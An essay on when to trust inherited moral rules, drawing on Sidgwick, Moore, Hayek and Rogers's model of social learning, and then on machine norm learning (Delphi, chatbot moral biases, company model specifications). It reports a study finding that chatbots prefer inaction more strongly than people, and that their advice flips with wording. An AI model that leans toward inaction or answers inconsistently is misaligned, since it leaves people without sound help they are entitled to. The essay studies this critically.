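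Sidgwick thought that a reformer risks much less by adding a rule than by replacing one, as long as he doesn't condemn everyone who fails to follow the new rule. He expected utilitarians to spend much of their effort enforcing rules that people already accept but rarely take seriously, especially rules against conduct that pleases a few people and does greater but less obvious harm to many. He also observed that a reformer is more convincing if he gains nothing from the change, because otherwise people will assume he is selfish, however good his argument.

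Moore was more sceptical about new rules. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* he complained that moralists often propose rules that most people can't follow, or that would do good only if human nature were different. He also thought it mattered little whether a proposed rule would be better if everyone followed it, because one person probably can't get everyone to follow it. This is often true of someone acting alone, but the families who pledged to stop binding their daughters' feet acted together, and Moore's argument gives no reason against joining such a pledge.

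Moore's advice about existing bad customs is more flexible. He saw a strong presumption in favour of following them, because one person may do no good by breaking a custom that everyone else keeps. If theft is common, one man's honesty may achieve very little. But Moore did not say that we should always conform, because someone who breaks a harmful custom also sets a useful example.

Hayek recommended judging one rule in the light of the others. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, quotes his remark that in improving our values "we must take for granted much that we do not understand". Judging rules this way helps a reformer notice when a change would upset another useful practice, but it helps less when a whole group of rules is bad. A rule that wives must obey their husbands fits with rules that stop wives from owning property or leaving home, so a critic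 who took those other rules for granted might see nothing wrong with it. Hayek accepted that general principles of justice might require changes to whole sections of judge-made law, and thought this was partly why societies need legislation. But legislators would still have to decide which principles to trust.

### Secret departures

Sidgwick also admitted that it can sometimes be right to break a rule that you want everyone else to keep. One traveller may do no damage by crossing a bridge that would break under a marching army. Similarly, it would be a disaster if everyone chose celibacy, but a few people can do so without harm because we can rely on most people wanting to marry.

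We can't count on people to be honest in the way we can count on them to marry. People would want to marry even if they didn't think celibacy was wrong, but they are reluctant to lie largely because they think lying is wrong. If everyone agreed that a person may lie whenever few others do, that reluctance would fade. Sidgwick therefore concluded that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie by arguing that lying would remain rare. He thought someone in actual society might, as long as other people did not learn from the example.

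This led him to conclude that an act that would be wrong in public may be right in secret. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion comparatively secret too, and might reasonably want most people to reject it. He knew that ordinary people would find this paradoxical, and he also gave utilitarian reasons for siding with them: people cannot disapprove of harmful acts they don't know about, and hiding one's conduct damages the habit of telling the truth.

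Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. If Ted tells nobody, his breach sets no bad example, so he avoids one of the harms Moore described. But nobody can tell him that he has misread the situation, and he has less reason to be careful. If secrecy raises his rate of misjudgement from 20 to 35 per cent, he needs a gain of about 8.3 times the loss, which is more than he needed when his example did harm but he judged better. Mill's policy of stating exceptions openly and defining their limits avoids this problem because other people can dispute the exceptions.

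### When circumstances change

A rule that suited past conditions may do harm now. Moore thought some rules were fairly safe from this. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* he argued that respecting property, keeping promises and working hard are useful in every known society, because people everywhere want to live and to own things. He thought rules about chastity were less secure. Utilitarians usually defended them by assuming that spouses are jealous and that fathers care specially for their own children, and he could imagine a civilised society without these feelings. Other conditions can change even if these feelings remain. Contraception and paternity tests, for example, have weakened Sidgwick's defence of the double standard.

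Competition between groups does not solve this problem. Whitman points out that selection can fit a rule closely to its conditions only if those conditions last long enough, and he quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's remark that species "lag behind a changing environment". A rule may even cause the change that makes it harmful. A village that encourages large families may settle empty land faster than its neighbours, then go hungry once the land is full.

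A rule's age is therefore evidence of its usefulness only under conditions like those in which people followed it. If villagers have kept a rule for 600 years, but the danger it protected them from disappeared 20 years ago, only the last 20 years are evidence of whether it is useful now. That evidence may be very weak, because people often keep following a rule out of habit.

To apply this test, we need to know which conditions mattered, and Hayek argued that people often don't. A Tukanoan cook who moved to a place where only sweet manioc grew could safely stop leaving it for two days, because sweet varieties contain much less cyanide. But if she knew nothing about cyanide, she might just as easily stop for an irrelevant reason, such as having bought a better pot. A reformer who says that times have changed should therefore be able to explain what the rule did and why it no longer does it.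 This also limits Greene's advice to rely on reasoning for unfamiliar problems, since we may not recognise what is unfamiliar about them.

### Testing a rule's history: lending at interest

Several facts about a rule's history should affect how far we trust it.

| Question | Raises trust | Lowers trust |
|---|---|---|
| How soon did people see the rule's effects? | Quickly, and they could trace the cause | After decades, or never |
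| Who shaped it? | People who also bore its burdens | People who gained at others' expense |
| How did it spread? | Separate societies developed it | Societies copied it from one source |
| What happened when people tried something else? | They chose to return to it | They did better, or nobody was free to try |
| In what conditions did it last? | Conditions like today's | Conditions that have disappeared |

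The ban on lending at interest has a mixed record. Villagers could see when a family lost its land to a moneylender, but not when a workshop failed to open for lack of a loan. The ban restrained rich lenders, so it was not simply a rule the rich made for their own benefit, although rulers with large debts may have welcomed it. Stewart found such bans in many societies with little commerce, which is some evidence that they were useful there. But Christian Europe took its ban partly from the Hebrew Bible, so we shouldn't count every European country as a separate case. England's Parliament allowed interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, banned it again in 1552, and restored the earlier law in 1571. The restoration suggests that the ban no longer suited English conditions, though lenders may also have had more influence by then.

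The change in who was borrowing matters most. Suppose a ban prevents 100 loans a year. Each loan to a desperate family would have lowered total welfare by 4 units, and each loan to someone starting a business would have raised it by 3. In a farming district where 90 of the borrowers are desperate, the ban raises welfare by 360 − 30 = 330 units. In a port where only 20 are desperate, it lowers welfare by 240 − 80 = 160 units. The fact that the ban helped farmers for centuries is no evidence that it helps the port. Even in the farming district, it does good only if neighbours or the church help the families who can no longer borrow.

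Sidgwick thought that economists could predict how condemning moneylenders affects a community's wealth, but that someone would still have to weigh wealth against everything else that affects happiness. A merchant in the port who wanted to lend to a shipbuilder at interest would be a poor judge of this, because he would profit from the loan. If he argued publicly for reform, his neighbours could check his reasoning, though they would probably listen more readily to someone with no money to lend. They could also follow Hayek and compare the ban on interest with their other rules. If they already let a man charge rent for a ship, it is hard to see why he may not charge interest on a loan to build one.

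They could lift the ban on interest for business loans and keep it for families who borrow to eat. This would preserve most of the protection that made the old rule useful, but the narrower ban would be harder to enforce, because a lender could easily describe a hungry farmer's loan as an investment in his farm.

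## Whether copying human norms captures good rules

A merchant who argues for lifting a ban on interest has at least asked what the ban does. People don't ask this about most of their rules, which they copied as children from whoever was around. A simple model from anthropology shows that a population can copy a great deal and be no better off, even though copying seems like an easy way to get good rules because the learner benefits from other people's experience without repeating it.

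### Rogers's result

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose members choose between two behaviours. Which behaviour is better depends on conditions that sometimes change. Some snerdwumps work out the better behaviour for themselves, though the learning itself lowers their fitness somewhat. The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

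Suppose villagers must choose between planting on high ground and in the valley. The right choice gains 1 unit and the wrong one loses 1. A villager who tests the soil always chooses correctly, but testing reduces his gain by 0.2, leaving him with 0.8. A copier avoids that reduction. In each generation there is a 10 per cent chance that a flood or drought changes conditions, after which either choice is equally likely to be right.

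While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who tested the soil a generation ago, and they average 0.9. Copying therefore spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and a choice they pick up may go back to a test that somebody made many generations earlier. If *p* is the proportion of copiers and *u* the chance that something upsets conditions, a copier averages

(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)/(1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

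| Villagers who copy | Average for a copier | Average for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| All | 0 | – |

Copying stops spreading when about 56 per cent of the village copies, because copiers then average 0.8, the same as testers. The village is then exactly as well off as it was before anyone copied. Copiers avoid the 0.2 that testers lose by testing, but they lose the same amount on average through outdated choices.

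Rogers thought most people would agree that culture has helped humans to survive, and inferred that his model must be missing something that explains how. He also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because it assumes that a behaviour works equally well however many others adopt it. This may be true of planting, but the right side of the road to drive on depends on which side other drivers use. Rogers's problem is therefore most serious for rules whose value depends on something other than agreement, such as whether a food is safe for infants or whether beating children does them good.

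### Better ways to copy

Rogers listed several things his model leaves out. In the model, people are no more likely to copy successful people than others, and they never improve on what they copy.

Copying the successful helps the person who does it. If a single villager copied whichever of two neighbours had the better harvest, he would average about 0.86 in the settled village, where ordinary copiers get 0.8. But others would then adopt his method, fewer would test the soil, and the information would go out of date again. As long as some villagers still test and get 0.8, the mix of testers and copiers can stabilise only when copiers also get 0.8.

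Copying successful people is also a flawed way to learn moral rules, because a person's success shows only how his conduct affected him, not how it affected others. For example, a boy who copies the richest man in a slave-owning district will learn to own slaves.

Copying the majority also gives a small advantage in ordinary times. A villager who did what most of three neighbours did would average about 0.83. But copying the majority works badly just after conditions change, because few adults have adopted the behaviour that suits the new conditions, and copying the majority makes a rare behaviour rarer.

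Checking whether a copied choice still works makes much more difference. Suppose everyone copies first, gives up 0.05 to check the choice, and tests the soil only if it no longer works. The right choice changes in about 5 per cent of generations, because half of all floods and droughts leave it the same. Each villager then averages 1 − 0.05 − (0.05 × 0.2), or 0.94, which is more than anyone gets by testing alone. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed this solution to Rogers's problem in 2007 and called it critical social learning.

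The solution depends on how much effort checking takes. A villager in this village who copied without checking would average 0.9, so once the effort of checking lowers a villager's average by more than 0.09, villagers do better to skip it, and outdated choices begin to accumulate. A market's rule about weights is easy to check, but a rule about disciplining children is not.

### What copying leaves out

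A copier can learn what people do without learning why. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing. When the box was transparent, so that this was visible, the chimpanzees mostly left the step out, while the children mostly copied it. The children's habit would help them with manioc, where the step that looks useless removes the cyanide. But it also preserves useless steps, and someone who doesn't know what a step is for can't tell when to drop it.

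Exceptions to a rule are easy to miss because people seldom state them. Adults who teach a child to keep promises don't usually add that the child may break one to help someone who has stopped breathing. Suppose one case in 200 is a true exception. A learner who observes 100 cases has about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing one. A learner who does see someone break the rule still has to work out whether breaking it was justified.

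The rules people profess also differ from the rules they follow. In a 1996 study by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, people kept diaries of their lies. Students reported about two a day, and other adults about one. A learner who copied what these people said about lying would acquire a stricter rule than one who copied what they did. It isn't obvious which rule would be better. Some of the lies were presumably kind and others merely convenient, and the stricter rule might help correct people's tendency to excuse themselves.

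People can also misjudge what others think. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2020 that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately approved of women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Someone who learned the local norm from what men said in public would have copied a restriction that most of them did not want.

### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

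Machines that learn norms from people make some of the same mistakes. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough experiment, in which researchers trained a model called Delphi to predict how Americans judge everyday situations. They started with a language model that had already been trained on commonsense reasoning, then trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white Americans whom earlier researchers had paid.

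Delphi's answers matched people's 92.8 per cent of the time on situations it had not seen in training. General-purpose language models without special training scored between 60.2 per cent (GPT-3, from 2020) and 79.5 per cent (GPT-4, from 2023). Much more capable models have replaced these, so the gap can't be used to judge what models can do now.

Delphi could handle many exceptions. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. In a test with 259 situations, adding a detail always moved its verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5 per cent of cases. Delphi learned more from a mixture of examples that included detailed cases, such as "speaking loudly in a library", than from a set seven times as large that contained only actions without context. This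 suggests that a learner who sees rules applied in context can pick up exceptions that nobody stated.

Delphi still missed some points that people find obvious. Jiang and colleagues mention "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of unusual query on which Delphi could go wrong, and note that their data contained few cases that weigh costs against benefits. People rarely bother to say that jobs don't justify genocide, so a machine that learns from what people say may never learn this. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers also found that Delphi struggled with acts that might be illegal. They thought being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but the right answer is less clear in an emergency.

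In another test, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, and with roughly 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi had learned both how the world treats such people and how people think it ought to treat them.

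The 92.8 per cent figure measures agreement with the people who supplied the judgements, and they may be wrong. It can also hide failures on exceptions. If Ted faced 1,000 decisions about promises and 50 were exceptions, a machine that always told him to keep his word would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every exception. Delphi did better than this on the cases its makers designed, but a high average score alone could not have shown that.

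Jiang and colleagues based Delphi's design on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements about particular cases. They did not offer Delphi as a source of moral truth. Rawls later held that general principles of justice must also correct those judgements. The researchers therefore tried adding examples about social justice, which reduced disagreement with the plainly worded rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a version that combines Delphi's answers with ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill". These corrections need a standard from outside the judgements for deciding, for example, that the crowd's view of the poor is a prejudice but its view of the bear is not.

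Training can also introduce errors that people don't make. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several leading chatbots of 2024 and to samples of Americans. The chatbots preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. For example, someone who asked whether to break a promise might get different advice by asking whether to keep it. The researchers traced these biases mainly to the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

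### Silly rules

A learner who copies everything will copy pointless rules too. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that this may be an advantage. They call a rule "silly" if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. They modelled groups whose members must judge whether others will enforce the rules that matter.

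Suppose a trader arrives in a town and wants to know whether its people punish theft. In strict towns people rebuke 90 per cent of offences, and in lax towns 10 per cent. Seeing three offences, all rebuked, multiplies the odds that the town is strict by 729 (9 × 9 × 9). At one theft a year, this takes three years. If the town also has a rule about hats that someone breaks weekly, she can learn the same thing in three weeks, provided that people who enforce one rule also enforce the other. In the model, groups with more silly rules recovered better when members lost confidence in enforcement that was in fact reliable. When enforcement was unreliable, members gave up on these groups sooner.

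In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) found a related benefit in a simulation. Their agents learned by trial and error to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They were better at learning to avoid the berry when eating it was taboo and other agents punished them immediately. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped even more, because the agents got more practice at enforcing rules and learned sooner to enforce the taboo on the poisonous berry.

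Both results depend on the silly rule doing little harm. A rule about hats harms almost no one, but a taboo that keeps fish from infants looks just as arbitrary to an outsider and may stunt their growth. The researchers also chose the taboos in the simulation and rewarded agents for punishing those who broke them. The agents could not assess whether a taboo was worth enforcing, and they would presumably have learned to punish one another for eating the most nourishing berry if that had been taboo. The findings give a learner a reason not to discard a rule merely because it looks pointless, but they don't help it recognise a harmful one.

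### Fitting in locally

Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Joel Leibo and colleagues would see this as a central kind of failure, because they argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that people are guided mostly by a sense of what is appropriate in a given place and role. People behave differently with friends than at the office, and a machine that writes comedy should likewise behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints. On this view, designers are wrong to look for one set of values to build into every machine, because people have never agreed on one and have found ways to live together anyway.

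This is sensible for greetings, table manners and much of working life, where a behaviour is right mostly because it conforms. It is less convincing when the people who set the local standard are not the ones it harms. In a household where everyone expects the wife to obey, a machine that learned what was appropriate there would help to enforce her obedience. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the household also belongs to a wider society with its own laws and standards, but this helps only if that society is less unjust than the household.

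### How two companies treat shared norms

Companies that build general-purpose models have to decide how far those models should follow ordinary norms. In its first Model Spec, the 2024 public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI listed respect for social norms under the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI". This suggests that the company was concerned more with its reputation than with what norms achieve.

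The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec moves following relevant social and professional norms under "care", one of five values, together with attention to the people a model's actions affect, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Following these norms is a default, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most defaults. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is organised around values because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

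OpenAI puts limits on that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Copiers have the same problem with exceptions, since a learner who sees only easy cases can't tell which of several possible rules to learn. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

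Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for rules, which imitation alone tends to lose. But Anthropic also wants Claude to have a very strong default of acting in conventional ways and respecting values that most people hold, such as keeping commitments and opposing murder and torture. Claude may explore unusual moral conclusions in discussion, but if its reasoning seriously conflicts with these values, it should treat the conflict as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however persuasive it seems.

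This default is close to Moore's argument that someone who thinks he has found an exception to a useful rule is probably mistaken. It has the same weakness, because a society's shared convictions can be wrong. A machine with this default, trained on the opinions of slave-owners, would have taken an argument for abolition as evidence that its own reasoning was wrong. Anthropic could reply that its list includes opposition to exploitation, which counts against slavery, but that reply works only because people have already improved the list. It could also reply that a machine can argue openly for a reform without acting on it alone, an answer Mill would have approved of.

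Claude's constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than ordinary norms do. Most people think it is fine to say you love a present you dislike, but Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies like this. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others, so an exception that works for people may not work for Claude.

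### New agents and old rules

A learner that copies human norms accurately will have rules about as good as the ones it copied. Those rules are worth having only if the tendency claim is true of them as people practise them, with their exceptions. They can be worth having even if the best-rules and origin claims are both false, although evidence that a rule spread because it did good would help us judge it where nobody has measured its effects.

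If the learner is also to follow the rules instead of judging each case, the reliance claim must hold for that learner. It could hold for Ted but not for a machine, or the reverse. A machine may misjudge fewer ordinary cases than Ted because it is never in a hurry to get to the harvest and doesn't want Belinda's gratitude. But Ted knows his neighbours, while a machine often has only a stranger's typed account. People who want the machine to make an exception have a motive to lie, and if they learn which story works, they will all use it.

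The tendency claim also has to be true in the conditions the new agent creates. People may by custom notice who walks into a church or a clinic, and this did little harm when the only observers were neighbours who soon forgot. It would do much more harm if the observer were a machine that remembered every face. Similarly, the norm that anyone may write to a legislator is useful while each letter takes somebody an evening, but not if one person can send a million. Nobody stated these limits because human memory and patience enforced them, so a machine that copied the norms would not learn them. Sidgwick's bridge could carry one traveller but not an army, and a widely used model is more like the army, because every copy tends to make the same exception.

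Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong about when a promise lapses. About 50 people will get bad advice, and some will discover this by talking to the other 950. If they all consult copies of one model with the same 5 per cent chance of error, the expected number is still 50, but either everyone gets good advice or everyone gets the same bad advice. If the advice is bad, they can't discover the error by comparing it with what the others were told.

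People may then learn their norms from machines that learned them from people. In Rogers's terms, more villagers would copy rules and fewer would test them. If convenience raised the share of copiers from 56 to 90 per cent, their average would fall from 0.8 to 0.47. But machines could also make rules easier to check, for instance by comparing hundreds of towns that changed their lending rules in different years.
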